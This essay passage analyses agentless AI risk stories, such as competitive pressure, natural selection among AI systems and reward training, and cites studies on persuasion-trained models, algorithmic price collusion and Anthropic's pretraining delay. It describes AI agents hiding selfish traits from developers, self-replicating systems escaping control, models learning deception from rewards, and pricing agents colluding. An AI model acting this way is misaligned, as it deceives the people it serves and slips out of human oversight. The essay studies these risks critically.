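These studies measure the effect of a firm's overall productivity, and oversight accounts for only part of that. Suppose that dropping oversight makes a firm 5% more productive, and that firms grow two percentage points faster per year for every 10% of extra productivity. Firms without oversight would then grow one percentage point faster per year, and would need about 440 years to go from 10% of the market to 90%.

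Real firms often fail to make the most efficient change. This is a problem for Critch's Production Web, a story in which no company misses an improvement for long and competitive pressure eliminates slower production processes, including humans. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave large Indian textile plants free advice on basic management, such as recording defects and organising stock, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had not known about these practices or had not believed they would help. Competition had not driven the badly run firms out, partly because tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and partly because owners trusted only relatives to run new plants, which limited how far a well-run firm could expand.

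Critch's management software could weaken some of these barriers. A vendor would want to tell factory owners about it, and owners could install a copy in a new plant instead of finding a relative they trust to run it. Evidence from human-run firms may therefore understate how quickly automated firms would displace the rest. The stories still depend on each step of automation being profitable when firms take it, which Critch assumes.

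### What it costs to look after people

Christiano thought companies would give up little by preserving human values. He relied on an argument by Shulman, who thought the loss of efficiency would be very small even over cosmological time. A company that invests now and pays out later loses only what it has to spend on people in the meantime.

The formula for the speed of a takeover shows how small a handicap it is to spend some resources on people. Suppose one group of companies reinvests everything and grows at a rate g. Another spends a share c of what it would have reinvested on people, so it grows at (1 − c)g. The first group needs ln 81/(cg) years to go from 10% of the economy to 90%, and during that time it grows by a factor of 81^(1/c). This factor doesn't depend on g, so faster growth makes the takeover happen sooner but doesn't reduce the amount of growth it requires.

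| Share set aside for people | Growth the ruthless group needs |
|---|---|
| 1% | a factor of about 10^191 |
| 10% | a factor of about 10^19 |
| 50% | a factor of 6,561 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so if people cost 1% of investment, growth would reach physical limits long before the ruthless group took over.

Critch agreed that supporting humans is a small burden in the long run. But he thought that groups that care only about power would have a large advantage early on, while several groups are racing to build powerful AI, and would quickly outcompete the others. At that stage, looking after people could mean slower decisions as well as providing food and housing. If requiring human approval halved a group's growth, the last row of the table would apply, and the ruthless group would need just under 13 doublings, or about 13 years if it doubled in size every year.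 Critch gave no estimate of the early advantage, though, and a group that found a way to keep people in charge with less loss of growth would move up the table.

Shulman separately replied that a few governments could force a slowdown, accept a large "tax" for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, because they produce so much of the world's output. He put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He thought these governments could lose this ability if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

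The table also applies only if everyone keeps what they own. Christiano thought competition of this kind was most likely to cause harm through war or a scramble for territory in space where property rights are insecure. A group that can seize its neighbour's factories doesn't have to outgrow it 81-fold. Anyone whose argument relies on conquest has to explain why governments would fail to prevent it, because growth rates can't show that.

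### AI systems as the population

The AI systems themselves could also be the population. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will be, because they will meet Lewontin's conditions. On his account, AI agents will differ in their goals and abilities. Later versions will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt them or reuse their data and designs. Some versions will spread further than others. He concludes that the only open question is how intense the selection will be, and expects it to be intense if companies or countries compete hard.

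He predicts that the most successful agents will be "selfish", meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will sometimes do worse. If a company can easily switch off one AI system but relies on another in its daily work, it is more likely to switch off the first.

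These examples make selfishness plausible, but Lewontin's conditions alone show only that some traits will spread, not which ones. To establish that selfish agents will spread, Hendrycks needs to show that selfishness covaries positively with growth. Selfishness could instead slow growth, because the agent that breaks the law may bring its owner fines, and customers may avoid software they can't remove. A study of software contracts could compare renewal rates for products that are easy to leave and products that are hard to leave.

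Selection among AI systems may have fewer competitors to act on than the number of running copies suggests. A million copies of one model with the same instructions differ very little from one another, and what happens to one copy usually has no effect on the model's successor. Most of the variation is between models and between the ways customers set them up.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution in wild animals gives a misleading picture of AI. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs on a breeding farm meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Wild animals become selfish because nobody chooses which of them reproduce, whereas developers choose which AI systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that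 domesticated means safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and some armies will want lethal machines.

In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipated the objection that developers may select against selfishness. He argues that others may still build more selfish agents that win more business, and that an agent that understands how its developers judge it may hide the trait. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the trait came from. They grant that such an agent could subvert its developers' attempts to domesticate it.

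Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition generally makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too. Critch similarly concedes, citing policy research, that historical races have gone "to the top and middle" as well as to the bottom. But the airline example works because crashes are visible and kill the airline's own customers. If an AI company's mistakes mostly hurt strangers, or take years to appear, its customers have less reason to leave. Boudry and Friederich list two other differences: AI has far more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, and its designers understand it much less well.

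In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem, though a safely enclosed one. Parasites evolved in it, although nobody had selected for them. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, closer to an ecosystem than ordinary AI development is. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans wrote the coding tests that decide which of these agents produce successors.

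The three scientists object that control is already spread among many people, because anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published its parameters. One company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever holds users' attention. Boudry answers that many people with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were, and that their different tastes should produce many kinds of AI instead of one selfish kind.

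However, a harmful trait can spread without blind selection. The covariance in Price's equation is the same whether or not customers or managers choose, and a trait can spread because it accompanies something people want. Boudry and Friederich themselves give the example of farmers who bred potatoes without understanding genetics and sometimes ended up with poisonous ones. Breeders can correct such a mistake once people fall ill. As Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures.

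They also worry that developers select for intelligence, which allows people to control other animals. Boudry points out that decades of selecting stronger chess programs did not make them harder to control. That is weak reassurance, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a company's passwords can do much more.

AI systems differ from firms most in speed. Hendrycks notes that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems could pass through many in a few minutes. At a growth advantage of 0.2 per generation, a variant would go from 10% to 90% in 22 generations, however long a generation lasts. But selection can't act faster than differences in success appear. If customers decide once a year whether to renew a contract, producing a thousand versions in between adds variation but no extra rounds of selection by customers. Selection by automatic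 tests can be much faster, but then the traits that spread will be those that raise test scores.

All these writers agree that AI systems that reproduce without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say they make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible. In such an ecosystem, they expect attempts to remove AI systems to favour the hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks self-replicating systems will probably escape at some point, but expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

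The Hungarian research network HUN-REN reports that the three scientists want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Regulators would need to know when a system requires such control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing how capable of evolving each deployment is, and ask for measurable thresholds. An investigator could reasonably measure copying, inherited changes and differences in spread, and put them into Price's equation.

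For now, most AI systems acquire their traits before any customer chooses between them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. A system may deceive its users because deception earned high scores in training, even if no deceptive system has ever outsold an honest one.

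## When learning from rewards is the mechanism

If a board skips a check-in and then has a good quarter, it may skip the next one too. Psychologists call this reinforcement, and Elster's crying infants are another example. It can happen without the board foreseeing the gain or any careful company going bankrupt. In imitation, the board responds to someone else's results instead of its own.

Philippe Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, a translation of a reply to Elster first published in 1982, calls reinforcement by far the most significant mechanism behind functional explanations in social science. Natural selection spreads a habit by favouring the firms or animals that have it, whereas reinforcement selects the habit within a single firm or animal. Reinforcement can therefore explain a change in one company as well as in an industry. But it requires somebody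 in the company to notice, however vaguely, that the habit and the good result go together, which natural selection does not.

Van Parijs adds that selection depends on doing better than others, while reinforcement often depends on doing well enough. An organisation that is satisfied with its results stays as it is, and one that isn't tries other things more or less blindly until something works. So very bad arrangements probably won't last, but the best one won't necessarily win.

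This difference can decide whether oversight survives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two firms earn 3 each if both keep oversight and 1 each if both drop it, while a firm that drops it alone earns 4 and its rival earns 0. Suppose one firm drops it by accident. If firms copy whoever earned more last year, the other firm drops it too, and both earn 1 from then on because neither ever sees a rival doing better. If instead each firm repeats what it did when it earned at least 2 and switches otherwise, the other firm still drops oversight, but both then earn 1 and switch back, so both have oversight again two years after the accident. If the threshold were 1 instead of 2, neither firm would restore it.

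The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that imitation can drive firms' profits to zero. When several firms sell the same product at one market price, and that price is above the cost of a unit, the firm that sells the most earns the most. The others copy its output, so total output rises and the price falls to the cost of a unit. Each firm would have earned more if all had produced less.

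Elster (1983), in *Reply to comments*, wrote that Van Parijs's view was fairly close to his own, but that they disagreed about the nature and importance of mechanisms that work without intention. The anthropologist Michel Verdon (1985), in *Midwife or Toad?*, was much harsher about the book in which Van Parijs had set out the idea. Durkheim had said that rituals strengthen the bonds between people and their group, and Verdon thought it added nothing to say that people hold rituals because rituals give them the best chance of satisfaction. He also thought that nobody could refute this kind of explanation. If a marriage custom appears where the theory predicts, a defender can credit reinforcement. If it doesn't, the defender can say that the researcher overlooked some condition or, if she checked them all, that two different customs may each be better than their nearest alternatives.

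The objection holds when "satisfaction" means whatever would explain the habit, but not when someone says beforehand what the reward is and how it reaches the people who act on it.

### A feedback loop that engineers build

Developers have to answer both questions to train an AI system. In one common kind of training, a model produces several outputs, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If customers provide the scores, the market's response changes the system's later behaviour. Elster found this kind of feedback missing from many explanations, but here it is easy to identify because an engineer wrote it.

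A risk story about training on rewards needs to specify four things. The first is what the reward measures. Suppose a sales system makes a false claim, and the customer buys the product but returns it three months later. Training on sales rewards the false claim, while training on sales minus returns may not. The second is who chose the reward, because a manager who could have counted returns and didn't has made a decision that the story should include. The third is how often the developer updates the system, since a system that changes daily can drift a long way between annual audits. The fourth is what the system does less of as its score rises, which somebody has to measure separately because the score doesn't show it.

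*Selling in the Wild* (2026) tests a sales agent trained on real commercial conversations. Besides scoring the agent's selling, it checks whether the training made the agent worse at following a shop's policies.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

In "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), El and Zou trained language models to win over audiences and measured what else changed. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product, writing a campaign speech from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, and turning a news article into a social media post meant to get as many likes as possible. They instructed the model to stay true to the source in every task. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

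A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty characters from a dataset of short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two versions of each message. Every character read both, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the version that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each character would think of the two versions. They then had the audience choose between messages from each trained model and its untrained version, and had GPT-4o check both models' messages for problems.

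The table below shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen's gain | Qwen's flagged messages | Llama's gain | Llama's flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
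| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average and a similar amount of harm. Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. Some of the changes are easy to recognise as dishonest. After training, one pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta said 80 people had died, while the article had said at least 78.

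The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper and more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. The election figures combine a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

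Some of the problems were also rare, so a large relative increase can mean only a few extra cases. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to about 49, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of Qwen's sales pitches. That rise may not be real, and the pitches won hardly any more customers (a gain of 0.08 points).

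The labels are also broad. GPT-4o labelled a message as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, so a correct figure that the model writing the message had learned elsewhere would count. It labelled phrases such as "fight for the people" as populism, which El and Zou treat as a harm, though many honest politicians use such phrases. People who checked a sample of 100 messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but found that it often missed unsafe encouragement.

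El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. The gains in persuasion held up, as did the increases in populist language (19% on average) and misrepresentation (18%). But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. These results support a narrower finding than the abstract's, which is that training on approval made these models more persuasive and made exaggeration and charged political language somewhat more common.

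### Rivals or approval?

In the paper's experiment, both versions of each message came from the same model during training. No rival company wrote a better pitch, responded to the trained model or took its customers, and none went out of business. All the change happened inside one system, so in the Price equation it would belong entirely to the second term, for changes within firms. The Language Log post goes well beyond this when it describes the paper as a case of evolutionary forces acting on AI agents just as they act on people.

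A monopolist that trained its software on the same audience would therefore get the same result. A government with no opponents that trained a model to write popular announcements might too. Competition could still be why a company trains its software this way, but the experiment doesn't test that. A researcher could test whether rivalry adds to the effect of approval by training some models against a rival that is also learning, training others on whether the customer buys at all, and checking whether the first group misrepresents products more often.

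Whether the approval is real also matters. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the gain in persuasion carried over to human readers. But these people never received the product, and a buyer who finds that her watch case isn't silicone may not buy again. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

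*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulated customers are easier to sell to than real ones at the same points in sales conversations. After the sales agent pushed to close the deal, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers went on to deliberate, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed. An agent trained on the simulated customers would therefore learn to use pressure that loses real sales. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites similar findings, including that simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting a headline. It instead scores models on what people did in randomised field experiments.

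This only partly helps a critic of "Moloch's Bargain." A company that trained on real sales might get less pushy software than one that trained on simulated sales, but it would still have no reason to expect honest software unless customers discovered lies soon enough to affect the reward.

What the reward measures can matter more than whether a model is trained. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training a model on examples chosen for honest outcomes made it lie less often. In a short run of another method, in which the model kept learning from rewards as it went, deception rose by two percentage points when the reward favoured the business and fell by two when it favoured honesty, but both changes were within the range of chance.

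It also helps to know how a system behaved before anybody rewarded it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents bid against one another for work, and found a deception rate above 84% even when nobody had mentioned deception. Permission to deceive increased the density of the agents' lies but didn't help them win. A researcher who examined these agents only after they had competed might blame competition for habits they had from the start.

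### Software that learns to charge more

In research on pricing software, rival systems do learn from each other's behaviour, and the best-known result goes against the usual story about competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs ended up charging far more than competing firms should, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could communicate only through their prices.

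Each program used a method called Q-learning. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products and choose one of 15 prices in every period, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the price a monopolist would charge. The program keeps an estimate of how much each price is worth, given what both firms charged in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 15 prices, or 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

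new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, works as in the earlier example of two firms. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often as time passes. It has no model of its rival or of the customers. It takes later profits into account only because they have followed similar situations in the past.

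Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. The gain was smaller with three or four firms, but still substantial.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Economists use "collusion" only for prices that firms keep up by rewarding restraint and punishing anyone who undercuts. The programs kept prices up this way. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to the earlier prices. In one set of 1,000 runs, both programs were playing the best reply to each other about half the time, and on average they lost only about 0.2% by not playing it.

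The researchers also tested cases where punishment couldn't work. Programs set prices close to the competitive level if they could not remember the previous period or put little weight on future profits. With that weight, δ, at 0.95, the gain in profit was over 80%. At 0.35 it was 16%, much of which could come from the coarse list of prices. Learning from profits therefore doesn't lead to high prices by itself, but it did when the programs could see what their rivals had charged, remember it and gain enough from future profits.

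A weakness of this evidence is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. That would take 97 years for a firm that changed its price every hour, and about 19 months for one that changed it every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it.

Another dispute concerns whether the programs really collude. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes argued in 2021 that results like these depend heavily on how a program learns. If it updates only its estimate for the price it charged, prices can stay high, but if it also works out what other prices would have earned, prices come much closer to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that study explored mechanically, whereas theirs explored at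 random, and that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. The dispute affects an antitrust authority's choice of remedy. The authority can fix a failure to learn by requiring better software, but that software may also collude more effectively.

### Petrol stations and language models

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the same effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of their paper, margins rose by about 9% after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% when both did. The increase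 began roughly a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the software was learning.

The most informative comparison is with stations that had no competitors. If the software were just better at judging what drivers will pay, those stations should have gained too. But the economists couldn't inspect the software, and some of the rise may have happened without learning. If a program can match any price cut within minutes, a rival gains almost nothing by cutting, even if the program only follows a fixed rule.

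Language models remove the problem of slow learning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that programs like Calvano's often need long training and may be easy for competitors to exploit, whereas language models follow plain-language instructions and work in many settings. When Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets, the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms, and at least one kept prices above the competitive level in both market sizes. In an experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), language models running firms with several products divided the market by specialising,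 without exchanging messages.

These models read a record of past prices and profits, and they had already been trained on a lot of human writing about business. Unlike Calvano's programs, they did not have their parameters adjusted after each sale. Fish and her colleagues found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices, so the mechanism was closer to incentives than to trial and error.

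*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real firms use different models and instructions, update them at different times and know different things. Two copies of the same model may easily settle on a price because they reason alike, so an experiment with copies is weak evidence about firms that bought their software from different companies.

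Even with these doubts, the research on pricing shows rival systems learning to avoid competition. Calvano's programs kept prices higher, at their customers' expense. Alexander's account of Moloch would instead predict that sellers undercut each other until all of them were poor, as Vega-Redondo's imitators do. Anyone who claims that AI systems will compete away human oversight should therefore explain why the systems wouldn't learn to avoid that competition too. One plausible reason is that a lapse in oversight, unlike a price cut, is hard for a rival to see. Avoiding competition could also harm people, because companies that can quietly coordinate on prices might coordinate in other ways that their customers and governments don't want.

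### How far this carries to firms and states

These results apply best to firms that do something often and see the outcome quickly, as in pricing, advertising and customer service. A company that trains its software on clicks or sales is doing what El and Zou did, on a larger scale and with real customers.

Learning from rewards works less well for oversight, because the benefits of oversight arrive rarely. Suppose dropping a safety check saves money every year but brings a 1% annual chance of disaster. A company that drops it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, seeing only the saving each year. Reinforcement would strengthen the habit of skipping the check even if the expected loss were far larger than the saving. This supports agentless stories, because the mechanism doesn't require reckless managers. Insurers could counter it by charging for the risk every year,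 which would give managers a regular cost to learn from.

States get far fewer trials. Van Parijs saw this problem in the Marxist claim that societies settle on whichever economic system best develops their technology. People can try out new words or habits thousands of times, but a society can test an economic system only by replacing the one it has. If such changes are rare, a society is unlikely ever to hit on the best system, and if they are frequent, it hasn't settled on one. He thought the problem was serious but not decisive, because a society that abandons whatever it finds intolerable can still learn from a few trials, though only what to avoid.

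He thought conflict was a bigger problem. Reinforcement across a whole society requires its members to roughly agree on which results are good. When a ruling class would lose from a change that benefits everyone else, the outcome depends on who wins. The same applies to automation that pays shareholders and eliminates employees' jobs, so anyone telling a risk story has to specify whose satisfaction decides whether the practice continues.

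Armies at war get frequent feedback. If drones that choose their own targets hit more often, commanders can learn this within weeks, and other armies can copy them. No government gets such feedback about handing AI control of nuclear weapons, because decades without a nuclear war would look much the same whether the arrangement was safe or just lucky. A story in which governments hand over control anyway would have to explain the choice by what they expect or whom they copy.

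## Testing whether it matters who acts

Agentless stories imply that one company's decision to keep human oversight changes little, because another company will take its customers. Incentives, selection and learning from rewards could each produce this result, but none of them guarantees it. In a stag hunt, for example, if a firm is known to keep its oversight, that may lead its rival to do the same. The claim that it doesn't matter who acts is about events that didn't happen, so it needs evidence about what everyone else would have done.

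### A walk to a restaurant

In Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, if somebody distracts one person, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. The people at the front tend to choose the route, but they may change places with those behind without changing the destination.

The straggler's return depends on what Critch calls a control loop. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns on a heater if the room is too cold. The heater also has to be powerful enough to warm the room. The walkers have equivalent parts, since the straggler can see the group, wants to eat with it, and can walk faster.

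This loop brings back one person at a time. If the whole group decides to see a film instead, nobody brings it back to the restaurant. Critch points out that sometimes the easiest way to keep one person from going is to persuade everyone not to go. He suspects that with AI too, fixing or shutting down one system or company might be harder than changing how society is organised.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in comments posted as tkgilbert that a process is agent-agnostic when roles such as producer and consumer explain its major decisions better than particular agents do. He would look at whether a market has monopolies, regulators or unions before looking at what any one firm might do. He thought a disaster would most likely come through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

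Researchers can measure how far a role determines what its holder does. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did this by studying national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They chose these deaths because a bad economy doesn't usually cause them, whereas it can cause election defeats and coups. Economic growth often changed after an autocrat died, but there was much less sign of this in democracies, where other institutions limit what a leader can do. For AI companies, this suggests asking who can overrule the chief executive. If nobody can, it is less safe to assume that a successor would make the same decisions.

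### Why a practice would come back

Philip Pettit distinguishes two uses of functional explanation in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996). He accepts Elster's feedback condition for explanations of why a practice exists. But a practice's effects may also explain why it is resilient, and this second use only requires the feedback to be ready to operate.

Pettit imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes it off course, so it never touches a post. The posts explain why the ball would have stayed close to its line if something had pushed it, but not why it actually rolled straight.

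Pettit's social example is golf clubs. Membership brings business and professional people useful contacts, but suppose they join because they enjoy the game and never think about work. The contacts don't explain why they joined. But if members started to leave, they would notice they were losing business, and some would return. He calls this virtual selection, meaning selection that hasn't happened but would happen if the practice began to fail.

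Pettit (2000) noticed that this also affects people who prefer rational choice explanations. He had welcomed rational choice theory partly because it replaced functionalism, but he found that nobody could defend it as a general account of social life, beyond economic behaviour, without accepting explanations of resilience. For example, a man may visit his relatives out of habit, without weighing the costs, but start to weigh them if the visits become very expensive.

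Explanations of resilience can fail too, and Pettit's example is social stratification. The sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued in 1945 that unequal pay and prestige serve society by drawing able people into important jobs. Suppose they were right and the inequality disappeared. The harm from badly filled jobs would be spread thinly over the whole population, and no individual could recover the loss by becoming unequal again, as a golfer can by rejoining his club. The benefit to society explains the resilience of inequality only if some agency, such as a government, would notice the problem and restore unequal pay to solve it. Rich people might restore inequality because they gain from it, but then their gain would explain its return, rather than its effect on jobs.

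A well-understood example of a standby mechanism in biology is the one that keeps the numbers of males and females about equal. The philosopher Elliott Sober described it in his 1983 paper *Equilibrium Explanation*, using an argument from the biologist Ronald Fisher. Suppose a population has 40 males and 60 females, who have 120 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average three children each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren. If their children inherit the tendency, it spreads until there are about as many males as females, when it stops being an advantage. A shortage of females would correct itself in the same way.

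Sober argues that this explains the equal ratio without tracing the population's history, because very different starting points would have led to the same result. But it still relies on a mechanism, in which parents differ in their tendency to have sons, children inherit that tendency, and mates mix freely. In some wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another to mate with their sisters, so extra sons bring their mother few extra grandchildren, and mothers lay mostly female eggs. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every species returns to an equal ratio.

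Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson had earlier made a related distinction. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, one particular molecule breaks a bond in the glass, but the heat makes it almost certain that some molecule will. They called an explanation that cites the heat a "program explanation" and one that cites the molecule a "process explanation". Ylikoski argues that the two do not compete, because they answer slightly different questions. The molecule explains why the flask cracked at that spot and moment, and the heat explains why it cracked instead of staying whole.

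On this view, a board's decision can explain why one company ended its check-ins in March, and competition can explain why hardly any company in the industry still holds them. Neither explanation makes the other unnecessary, but Ylikoski's demand for a mechanism applies to both. Physicists can supply one for the heat, since they know why molecules hit the glass harder when heated.

### Competition as a control loop

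Critch says competitive pressure may itself be the control loop in his Production Web story, because it keeps the world "on track" towards faster production. If so, someone who identified the loop could predict that software will replace people, even without knowing whether it will replace managers or engineers first.

We can check this the way Pettit checks golf clubs. Suppose one automated company brings back its human managers and slows down. Its customers notice late deliveries and leave for rivals, so the company either reverses the decision or shrinks. A standby mechanism is therefore plausible when one company acts alone, but badly run firms persist in real markets, which suggests that the mechanism may be weak or slow.

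However, the loop has no fixed setting like a thermostat's, because customers compare the company with its rivals. If a law slowed every company equally, customers would have no faster company to switch to. Something outside the law's reach, such as a foreign producer, would have to restore the old speed. In Critch's third version, countries with looser rules do this by attracting automated companies. This is the only point in his three versions where somebody slows the process and it recovers. Elsewhere he mostly changes who automates first, which doesn't show that the process would resume after an interruption.

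Critch also tells a war story in which two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation. In one version, a faulty warning system launches the attack automatically. In the other, it gives false information to officers who have orders to retaliate, and they launch. Critch sees the same process in both. But the outcome may depend heavily on who the officers are. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, though the superiors might still have held back. Critch's two versions end the same way, but that doesn't show that all real officers would obey.

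### Taking one actor away

You can test whether an outcome depends on who acts by supposing that a particular actor stops doing a particular thing. The next step is to work out who would do it instead, how soon, and what would be lost. The loss includes anything the replacement would do worse, such as working more slowly or taking less care.

Who acts can matter much more at some steps than at others. Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention on the same day. Without Bell, telephones would probably have arrived only slightly later. In the Production Web, researchers publish the algorithm behind the management software, so if one vendor dropped out, others could sell much the same product. If the researchers had kept the algorithm secret, one company's decision might have determined for years whether such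 software was sold.

People who argue against one lab stopping alone often consider only who would take its place. Anthropic's scaling policy and a Fudan University summary of one pause proposal give much the same reasoning, that a lab stopping alone would fall behind and achieve little. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed down. This may be right, but how much a lone pause achieves depends on how far behind the competitors are.

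### Six weeks at Anthropic

A recent decision by Anthropic allows a quantitative test. Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

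The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is for a company that delays pretraining "while not stopping R&D", which suggests that Anthropic's own researchers make up most of the lost time. In an agentless story, the explanation would be that rivals carried on while Anthropic waited.

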